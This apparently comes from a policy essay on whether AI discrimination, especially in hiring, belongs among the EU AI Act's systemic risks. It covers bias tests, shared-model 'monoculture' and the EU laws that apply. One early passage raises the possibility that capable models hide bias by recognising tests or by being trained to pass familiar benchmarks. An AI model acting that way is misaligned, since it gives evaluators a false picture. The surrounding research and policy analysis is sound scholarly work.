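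Studies of dialect also complicate the idea that bias is becoming hidden. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) gave ten open models sentences in four varieties of English and measured how likely the models were to describe the speaker as, for example, a "shady" or "reliable" tenant. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative words than standard American English, while standard Nigerian English attracted fewer. The differences were small, only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail such as a person's favourite colour. They were differences in the probability of words, not in decisions about housing.

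In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 gave tweets in African American English worse ratings when the prompt named the dialect, and also when the models saw the standard version alongside the tweets. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were more careful when the prompt named race.

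These studies suggest that bias in recent models can be hard to detect, but it is less clear that capability is the reason. Some mechanisms that hide bias require a capable model, such as recognising a test or writing a convincing explanation. Others depend on training, since a developer can teach even a less capable model to avoid offensive statements and pass a familiar benchmark. None of the studies measured how much harder it is to find bias of the same size in a more capable model.

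Smaller biases are also harder to detect. Gao and colleagues could detect gaps of less than 1 point because they tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants. A software firm that tried a few hundred CVs would probably miss such a gap, even in an old, simple model.

### More decisions

Employers already use AI on a very large scale. Karvonen and Marks note that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, use language models in recruitment. According to Gao and colleagues, nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use screening software from Workday, which must face a class action over alleged discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. But we can't tell from these examples how many decisions involve the most advanced models, or whether employers would have used less AI if only older models had been available.

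In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap was 2.12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.61 points in the opposite direction, in favour of Black applicants, for its successor GPT-4o mini. Despite its smaller gap, the newer model would produce more unequal decisions in total if employers used it to screen more than about three and a half times as many people.

Hacker and colleagues warn that bias in one widely used model can spread across hiring, lending and content moderation, but note that many kinds of model can cause such harms, not only the most advanced. The audits measured how models treat applicants, not how many applicants each model screens, so they do not show whether greater capability leads to wider use. To show that it does, researchers would need evidence that employers gave models more decisions because the models had become more capable, not just cheaper or easier to buy.

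## Whether tests of a model predict discrimination in use

A provider has to assess its model before most customers have built anything with it. It can run bias tests at that stage, and Google and Anthropic have published results for their models. In 2025 several providers argued that discrimination is too hard to measure on a model alone. Whether they were right depends on how well these tests predict discrimination once the model is used in a hiring tool or at a bank.

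### Three ways to test for bias

The first method is to ask a model questions that it could answer by relying on a stereotype. In an example from *BBQ* (2021), the model has to say whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using the phone, but the text doesn't include that information. Each BBQ template also has a passage that supplies the missing fact, to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer when the evidence clearly contradicts it.

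In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), the bias score for the incomplete texts starts with the answers in which the model chose someone instead of answering "unknown". The score is +1 if all of those answers follow the stereotype and −1 if all of them contradict it. Testers then multiply it by the share of questions on which the model chose someone. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 8 of the other 10 and contradicts it in 2. Its score on those ten is 0.6, but its overall score is only 0.06. An employer who makes the model choose every time could see a score closer to 0.6.

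The second method compares a model's responses to two prompts that differ only in a name. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues gave models the same social worker's CV under the names John Harris and Diego Hernandez (*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, 2024). This method is close to the legal idea of direct discrimination, but a difference in results may have little to do with ethnicity. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues found that models used to rank applicants can be as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones (*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, 2025). Testers therefore also need pairs that differ only in a trivial detail.

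Association tests, the third method, measure which ideas a model links together. An early version used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are closer together when the words have related meanings. Testers calculated how much closer male words such as "brother" and "father" were to "programmer" and "engineer" than to words about the arts, then compared this with the result for female words. A version for language models gives the model the words "accountant is" and compares the probabilities that the next word is male, such as "he", or female, such as "she".

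### Early evidence on association tests

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether association scores predict bias in a finished program. They made word embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased pronoun program might make more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, association scores and the programs' bias rose together in a handful of conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

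Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests that used words from the application's own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the reverse experiment, in which a strong correlation disappeared when the two measurements used different datasets. An association test can therefore predict behaviour in an application when it closely resembles that application, but this is not much help to a provider that doesn't know what the application will be.

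In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) further trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Reducing the model's biased associations before this training barely changed the result. Biographies of surgeons that used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be correctly classified as those that used "she". Bias in the additional training data explained most of the variation. But balancing the number of men and women in that data didn't solve the problem either, so the original model still mattered.

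Some evidence points the other way. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested whether the effects of training a model to be less biased would carry over to four later tasks, and Steed and colleagues say it showed that such training can help. The result for RoBERTa is also less relevant to a customer who uses a modern model without training it further. A software firm that trains a model on an employer's past decisions may add a stronger bias than the model already had. If the firm only writes instructions for the model, the model's own tendencies probably matter more.

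### Tests closer to ordinary use

Newer studies test models on tasks people actually use them for. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three standard tests of gender stereotypes with three writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. They tested seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families and counted how often each model wrote about a man or a woman for each of 40 occupations.

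The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. Among the three Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, where a random choice would have been right three times on average. In the version published by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), scores on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with bias in the longer texts.

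With seven models, only a strong correlation would have been easy to detect, and stereotypes in a bedtime story are a different kind of harm from losing a job. But the results for the three writing tasks were also inconsistent with each other. A model that writes balanced stories may still write stereotyped exercises, so replacing an artificial test with one realistic task wouldn't be enough.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), a small study of current models, found the same gap between associations and decisions. Eight models divided 100 points among possible levels of social status for each of a set of Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships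 and legal aid. In five of the eight, including Gemini, an elite surname had practically no effect on those scores, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

Here the association test would have raised a false alarm. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes the related criticism that tests built from fixed templates make it difficult to distinguish a model that is aware of a bias from one that shows it. However, the candidates in the Chilean study came with clear evidence of merit, and bias may be more likely when a model has little other information.

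*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how 11 models ranked the urgency of calls to the police. Bias was near zero in the six of 15 scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. All the notable bias was in the other nine, where the threat was less clear. A provider that tested only the first six could have reported that its model was fair.

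### Fairness scores and the law

Even a realistic test may measure something with no legal relevance. In the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, five small models summarised 250 CVs, with each CV given names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants in turn. The researchers first scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a text matches a reference text. The scores were nearly equal across groups, and Llama 2 had the highest average, so a firm might have chosen it, believing it to be both good and fair.

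Another language model then played a hiring manager who read the summaries and chose whom to interview. With Llama 2's summaries, it selected white candidates at a rate about 5 percent higher than Black or Hispanic ones, although the CVs were the same. With Gemma 2's summaries, the gap was less than 2 percent. In one pair by a third model, John Harris's summary had a lower ROUGE score than Diego Hernandez's but was longer and more positive, and only Harris got the interview. The manager was simulated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real employers, but the experiment shows how a provider could equalise ROUGE scores between groups without equalising their chances of an interview.

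Discrimination law mostly covers decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a flat. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), if a protected group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the majority group's, that counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer must then justify the difference. EU law has no such fixed figure, but the ratio is a convenient way to trace how a model's bias affects decisions.

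### From equal scores to unequal interviews

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider tests its model on 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the surname is German or Turkish. The model scores each CV out of 100. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average score is 70 for German surnames and 69.5 for Turkish ones. With a pass mark of 60, the selection rates are almost equal.

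A supermarket then adds its own prompt describing the company and the kind of colleague it wants, which widens the gap from half a point to two points. Because it has many applicants, the supermarket also raises the pass mark to 85. It then replaces the matched pairs with 1,000 real applicants from each group. Those with Turkish surnames have slightly less experience in German shops, which lowers their average score by another point.

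| Step | Selected per 1,000, German surnames | Selected per 1,000, Turkish surnames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test, pass mark 60 | 841 | 829 | 0.99 |
| Supermarket's prompt, pass mark 60 | 841 | 788 | 0.94 |
| Supermarket's prompt, pass mark 85 | 67 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Same prompt and pass mark, real applicants | 67 | 36 | 0.54 |

The largest drop comes from the pass mark, which has nothing to do with ethnicity. A two-point gap affects few people when nearly everyone passes, but it removes a third of those who would otherwise have succeeded when only the best few pass. An easy test can therefore miss a bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every candidate, so their selection rates could not differ between groups.

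The last ratio reflects both the model's treatment of surnames, which would be direct discrimination, and the value placed on experience in German shops, which the supermarket might or might not be able to justify. A different pool of applicants could have hidden the bias. If the qualifications of applicants with Turkish surnames had raised their average score by three points instead of lowering it by one, 81 per 1,000 would have passed and the ratio would have been 1.21, even though the model still deducted two points for a Turkish surname.

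The assumed bias is roughly realistic, though it may be too large for some current models. At the lower pass mark, the supermarket's prompt creates a gap of about 5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks found somewhat larger gaps after adding company details, although theirs favoured Black applicants. But even the initial half-point gap (0.05 standard deviations) is larger than the effects of at most about 0.03 that Abdullah X found in the five models with practically no bias.

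A provider could reproduce the first three steps by testing several prompts and pass marks, but it couldn't reproduce the fourth without knowing who applies to the supermarket. The providers' objection is therefore strong for indirect discrimination and much weaker for direct discrimination.

### Why nobody can guarantee a fair model

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not fully solve the problem, because a general-purpose model cannot be fair in every use at once.

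One reason is that different uses need different information. A bank should usually ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Removing everything related to sex from a model would make it worse at medicine, and a provider probably couldn't do it anyway, because ordinary text contains so many hints about personal characteristics. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time on a trip to South America. The sentence wouldn't make sense if Portugal were removed.

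A model that treats groups equally by some measure in one region may not do so in another where the mix of people is different. Several common measures of fairness also conflict, so satisfying one means violating another. Finally, two models that each pass a fairness test can form an unfair system when one works on the output of the other. This could happen when one model summarises CVs and another ranks candidates using the summaries.

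Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are informal. The arguments are about whether a model can be guaranteed to be fair. The AI Act requires less, because a provider can assess and mitigate a risk without proving that its model is fair in every use. Anthis and colleagues themselves want developers to share data on how people use their models and to support tests for particular uses.

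If a supermarket had to justify a ranking of job applicants that disadvantaged one group, it would need to show that the ranking identified good workers. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies have examined whether models choose the right people, partly because researchers lack CVs for which they know the correct ranking. The paper proposes an audit method that doesn't require a known correct ranking and that a provider or an independent auditor could use.

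### Faults that only the provider can repair

A test can be worth running without predicting every use, which answers much of this scepticism. If a model gives lower scores to applicants with Turkish surnames in a realistic mock-up of a hiring tool, the provider has found a fault, even if it doesn't know how many people the fault will harm.

The reply is strongest where customers can't fix the fault themselves. Karvonen and Marks tried four different instructions against bias, including a reminder of the law and detailed fairness principles, and none worked reliably once they added realistic details. Hiding names may not be enough either. In their tests, models favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges. *Beyond the Name* reports that models could often infer ethnic background from the prose of CVs without names, though this had no detectable effect on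 who was shortlisted.

The internal correction by Karvonen and Marks worked without knowledge of the employer, but a customer renting a closed model can't apply it. They derived it from short invented scenarios, and it also reduced the bias with real CVs, with different companies and in the college test. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than half a percentage point for two of the four models, and by 3.7 points for the smallest.

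Four open models and two traits are not much evidence. Even if the method works widely, a provider could spend months removing an association that never affects a decision, as the Chilean study suggests. It could also fix the model for one use and make it worse for another. Paired prompts in realistic settings are therefore the tests most worth running, and association scores are at most a hint about where to look.

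If a carefully controlled test finds that a model treats identical applicants unequally, that is solid evidence of a fault. But a provider should not take a test that finds no unequal treatment as proof that there is none, because another prompt, language or pass mark might still reveal it.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for hacking or weapons risks share this weakness. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network. Whether that ability leads to harm depends on who gets access to the model, how skilled they are, whether its safeguards stop them and how well real networks are defended. Predicting harm requires assumptions about these factors, just as the supermarket example required assumptions about the prompt, pass mark and applicants. If the model fails, the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools.

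General problems with AI testing affect both fields. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in the evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that only 16 percent of them used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Anthis and colleagues also recall the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of advanced models. The bill's critics said developers couldn't guarantee safety because other people would use and modify their models in unexpected ways, an argument very close to the one against guarantees of fairness.

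Adversarial testing, which Article 55 requires, can also give unstable results. Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile questions to provoke four chatbots into offensive answers about women. Llama 3 looked like the worst of the four chatbots across all the questions, but the best on those written by Mistral, one of the seven models. In a similar experiment with questions about gay people, the larger of two Gemma 2 models looked less biased when asked a single question, but behaved worse when the question came in the middle of a conversation. These experiments tested for offensive language, but a tester checking whether a model gives dangerous help also has to choose which attacks to try and how long to continue.

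Hacking and discrimination still differ in what the user is trying to do. A hacker searches for instructions that work and may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. Testers who try as hard as they can to make the model succeed are therefore doing what a hacker would do. Employers don't normally search for the most discriminatory prompt. The harm they cause depends on the model's average behaviour across thousands of ordinary prompts, and the provider doesn't know what those prompts are.

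Capability tests have a real advantage in predicting harm from hacking, where attackers can often retry easily after a failed attempt. The advantage is smaller for biological weapons, because each failure uses up time and materials and the attacker may not know what went wrong. It is smaller still for harmful manipulation, which depends on the person being manipulated and on how a company has set up its chatbot. The difficulty of measuring discrimination could justify treating it differently from hacking, but it is a weak reason to list manipulation as a systemic risk and leave discrimination out.

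## Whether many users of one model turn bias into a wider harm

If one employer unfairly rejects an applicant, she can usually try another. But if the other employers' hiring tools run on the same language model, it may mark her down each time for the same reason. Each employer would know only about its own decision, but many such decisions could together shut her out of work. This is probably the best argument that discrimination can be systemic.

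### Monoculture and outcome homogenisation

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is to farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to cover similar systems, such as companies' tools trained on the same data or built on the same general-purpose model. This can lead to what the paper calls "outcome homogenisation", where certain people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with.

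The measure divides the share of people who actually fail everywhere by the share who would fail everywhere if each decision-maker's failures were independent of the others'. The second share is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as chance would predict.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the errors are independent, the probability that a qualified applicant is rejected by all ten is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten employers use one model in the same way, they reject the same people, so 20 percent of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten, which is almost 2 million times as many. Qualified applicants still get eight interviews on average in both cases, and each employer's error rate is the same, so an audit of any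 one employer would find no difference.

The result depends heavily on how many of the ten employers share the model. If nine share it and the tenth decides independently, 4 percent of qualified applicants are rejected everywhere. If eight share it and the others decide independently, this falls to 0.8 percent, and if five do, to 64 people in a million. If half the market used one model, almost nobody would therefore be rejected everywhere, but the applicants it wrongly rejected would still lose half their chances.

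Monoculture can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when several employers switch to the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even without a sudden breakdown and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. One intuitive reason is that employers who judge separately can notice good applicants whom others have missed.

### Errors that models share

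Real systems lie between the two extremes in the example. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different facts about the same people from US census records, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Sharing the records usually made the models fail the same individuals more often, though it hardly changed their accuracy. The effect was much weaker for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so a test that only compared groups would have missed most of the effect.

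Sharing a general-purpose model had less predictable effects. In a task with photographs of celebrities, tools built on one shared model were less likely to fail the same people than tools trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Outcomes were more alike when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small final component than when they retrained the whole model.

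*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three at a time, on 11 datasets of faces, speech and written reviews. In every dataset, all three services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of faces, the services misread the emotion in 28, 34 and 39 percent of pictures. All three were wrong on 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 4 percent expected from independent errors.

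When one service improved, it made relatively few of its gains on items that both competitors also got wrong. These items made up 27 percent of those it could have improved on, but accounted for only 10 percent of its gains on average. Some of them were probably just difficult. In a separate test on 656 pictures of skin lesions, two medical models showed no excess of shared errors on the pictures that two dermatologists both judged correctly.

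The largest comparison of language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). In its first set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

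That last result matters for the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. There is mixed evidence that bias grows with capability, but fairly consistent evidence that models' errors become more alike as capability grows. A provider could reply that more accurate models also make fewer errors, so fewer people may be harmed in total. Hacker and colleagues distinguish between the risk from one widely adopted model and the risk that several models fail in the same way. In the second case, responsibility is hard to assign because no single provider has caused the harm or can remove it.

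### Shared models in hiring

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 real CVs matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same quarter. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one model would have, but far more than independent choices would have.

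These figures include people who were unsuitable, and they count interviews rather than jobs. When Kim and colleagues gave each employer one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers, monoculture looked better for those who got a job, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could take the one they liked best. Monoculture also put people who could send only a few applications at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of finding a job when employers shared a single model, but raised it about sevenfold when employers chose at random.

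Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked whether exclusion falls more heavily on some groups. They used ten open models from ten companies, each in two versions. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the finished version was trained further to follow instructions and answer well. Each model chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant in most trials.

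The excluded share was 5.6 percent for the base models and 17.3 percent for the finished ones. If each model had favoured one of the two at random, the share would have been roughly 1 percent. Much of the increase probably reflects better judgement, since the finished models gave more weight to skills and experience and agreed more about who was better qualified. But they also called older applicants back 3.6 percentage points less often than the base models did. For the finished models, the excluded share averaged 20.1 percent among applicants over 45 and 14.5 percent among those under 35, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight combinations of race, gender and age.

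This is the most direct evidence that shared errors and discrimination can reinforce each other in language models. However, it concerns age rather than the racial bias that most critics of the Code discuss. The models mostly favoured Black and female applicants. They were fairly small (14 to 35 billion parameters) and were given short profiles instead of full CVs.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real applicants, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any. If the decisions had been independent, with each applicant facing the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, that figure would have been about 3 percent. Of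 those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any.

When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, no applicant was unacceptable to every employer, and even the least successful would have received 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. If they applied somewhat more widely than they actually had, they would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

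The same records show that checking only the average can miss discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, which satisfies the American four-fifths rule. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6 percent failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

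Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the study, said in a question-and-answer article from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that it was the first to show in real hiring data that relying on one vendor could keep some applicants from getting any interview. Her colleague Sarah Bana thought the most important result was the amount of bias, which is a different harm.

### Exclusion without discrimination

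Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued on philosophical grounds that exclusion from a whole sector is wrong even when it has nothing to do with race, sex or any other protected trait. But they think a single employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, does not normally wrong her. The employer is choosing staff badly, but it has no duty to applicants to hire efficiently, and she can apply to other employers, who have different quirks.

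When one algorithm replaces a thousand recruiters, it applies the same quirk everywhere. An applicant it rejects then loses access to work, which people need to support themselves and make choices about their lives. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, and that a meaningless criterion cannot provide one. Even a criterion that helps employers may not justify the exclusion if the harm is very great. The wrong therefore lies in the scale of the exclusion, and its seriousness depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how important they are.

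*Picking on the Same Person* adds that people who can never get work, credit or education also lose their standing as equals in society. That argument is strongest when exclusion is total, and much weaker when someone is rejected by seven out of ten employers.

One difficulty is that somebody has to be rejected when there are more applicants than jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses a later version of Creel's argument that partly answers this. In that version, the excluded can reasonably object to monoculture only if a practical alternative with little downside would reduce total exclusion, not just move it to other people. One possible alternative, which Creel and Hellman proposed, is to pick at random between several models that are about equally accurate. If one model screens out Alice and another screens out Juan, both would get some interviews, and employers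 would lose little or nothing.

The example of the ten employers shows how this harm differs from discrimination. Suppose a sixth of qualified applicants have Turkish surnames. A biased employer or model wrongly rejects 30 percent of them and 18 percent of the other qualified applicants, so the overall rate is still 20 percent. The table gives the share of qualified applicants whom all ten employers reject.

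| Situation | Turkish surnames | Other surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent employers, no bias | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Independent employers, all biased | 6 in 1 million | 1 in 28 million |
| One shared model, no bias | 20% | 20% |
| One shared model, biased | 30% | 18% |

When biased employers decide independently, every company discriminates, but almost no applicant is rejected by all of them. When employers share an unbiased model, many applicants are rejected everywhere, but there is no discrimination between the two groups. Both happen only when the shared model is biased, and people with Turkish surnames are then far more likely to get no interviews at all.

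This affects what the Code could usefully list. The drafters' December 2024 entry covered "large-scale illegal discrimination", so it would have applied to a biased shared model but not to an unbiased one that arbitrarily shut out a fifth of good applicants. ALLAI's proposal to list the market's concentration on a few similar models comes closer to covering both. Discrimination can also be serious without causing total exclusion, because an employer's duty not to discriminate doesn't depend on what other employers do.

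### Customised tools and human recruiters

Employers rarely use a model in exactly the same way. They write different instructions, set different pass marks and look for different skills. Karvonen and Marks found that a few details about a company could create or remove a bias, which suggests that two employers with the same model might well reject different people. The experiments with retrained models suggest the same.

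Customising models for each employer does not always prevent correlated rejections, though. Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client, using the client's own employees as examples of good staff, and rejections were still correlated. Its models all relied on the same kind of information, because applicants' game results stayed on file for up to 330 days. Language models that read the same CV could have a similar problem. Someone with an unusual career might get a poor summary each time, whatever the employer was looking for.

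A second objection is that human recruiters are biased too, and a shared model may be fairer. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants, while the ten employers' recruiters had each rejected 20 percent. The average qualified applicant would now get 9.5 interviews instead of eight, but 5 percent would get none, whereas almost everyone used to get at least one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the applicants who get no interviews. A sensible policy could accept the shared model and still try to prevent applicants from being rejected everywhere, for example by having a person read some of the applications the model rejects.

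It is also unclear how independent human decisions are. In the skin lesion test by Toups and colleagues, the two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the two models' did. But the models' shared failures were well above the expected rate for the darkest skin and slightly below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics recruitment data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of total rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of a single vendor's algorithms. But the earlier researchers deliberately made the applications equally appealing,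 which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in quality, and some of the correlation at pymetrics could arise because even independent recruiters would often agree about the weakest.

Economists also disagree about how much monoculture harms society as a whole. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But a small total loss can still fall on a few people, which worries Creel and Hellman.

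The argument's most serious weakness is the lack of evidence from real deployments of general-purpose models. The pymetrics tools were simple classifiers that scored game results, and the studies of language models are simulations. Evidence on lending is even thinner. Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper includes an experiment on 1,000 German credit records, but one of its models predicted the quality of a loan and the other its size, so the experiment cannot show whether two banks with the same model would refuse the same borrower. For now, it is reasonable to believe that shared models make rejections more alike, but nobody knows how many qualified people they shut out.

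### Data that would show the effect

A convincing study would follow the same applicants across many employers. For each application, researchers would need to know which model the employer's tool used, what instructions and pass mark were set, and whether a person reviewed the result. They would also need to know how many suitable jobs nearby used the same model to screen applicants, since even a few employers that screen independently make it much rarer for someone to be rejected everywhere.

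The hardest part is finding out who was qualified. Without knowing this, researchers can't tell whether models share an error or correctly agree. Employers could help by interviewing a random sample of the people their tools rejected, without telling the interviewers which candidates had been rejected.

Companies adopt AI at different times, which allows a useful comparison. If the number of qualified applicants rejected by every employer in a region rose after several employers had adopted the same model, but not after others had adopted different ones, using the same model would be the likely cause. If the increase were larger for older applicants or those with Turkish surnames than for equally qualified others, the shared model would also be spreading discrimination.

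No employer could do this study alone, and a model provider would struggle to. A provider could estimate how widely customers use its model for hiring, but several providers say they often have no direct access to business customers' data, and none can see what happens to applicants assessed by a competitor's model. Pymetrics could supply the records because it had screened people for all 156 employers itself. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different companies' biases match.

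Tracking real applicants across employers raises privacy problems, so a regulator might begin by sending one set of invented CVs through many of the hiring tools on the market, without needing access to the models' inner workings. This test would show which tools reject the same applicants and whether age or surname affects the results, but not how many real applicants the tools screen.

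## Whether other EU rules already cover discrimination by AI

When the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list, they argued that other laws and other parts of the AI Act deal better with some serious risks. To test that argument, suppose a woman with a Turkish surname applies for a job at the supermarket. The hiring tool ranks her 40th, and the supermarket interviews only the top 20. With a German surname, the same CV would have ranked 15th. The fault is in the language model, and neither the supermarket nor the software firm that built the tool has noticed it.

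Several EU laws are relevant, but they bind different companies and some do not apply yet. The dates in the table reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds in this case | Main demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality law | Supermarket | No unlawful discrimination in hiring | Already |
| Data protection law | Supermarket, and the software firm when it handles applicants' data | Fair use of data, limits on automated decisions | Already |
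| AI Act, Article 53 | Model provider | Documentation for the software firm | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 | Software firm | Manage risks, check data for bias | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Software firm and model provider | Written agreement on information and access | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Supermarket | Oversee and monitor the tool | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody | Assess effects on fundamental rights | December 2027 |
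| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Nobody | Assess systemic risks of very large platforms | Already |

### The applicant's claim against the supermarket

The applicant's strongest claim is under equality law. Member states have written the EU's equality directives into national law, which binds private employers. The supermarket can't excuse itself by saying it trusted the software. If the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the supermarket must prove there was none.

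Those facts are hard to find, because she knows only that the supermarket rejected her. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered a similar problem in the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview. The court held that Meister had no right to information about the person the company hired, but that a national court could treat an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. Someone rejected by software may be worse off, since even a cooperative employer may not know that the applicant's surname affected the score.

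If she wins, the supermarket pays compensation and perhaps stops using the tool. She would usually have no claim under employment equality law against the software firm or the model provider, since neither would have employed her. Other supermarkets could keep using the same model until their own applicants sued.

Still, an employer that fears such claims has a reason to demand guarantees from the software firm, which can then ask the model provider for the same. This is probably the best argument for the drafters' position, because it would put pressure on the model provider without any special rule for models. But employers will fear claims only if they expect applicants to find out about the discrimination.

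### What data protection law adds

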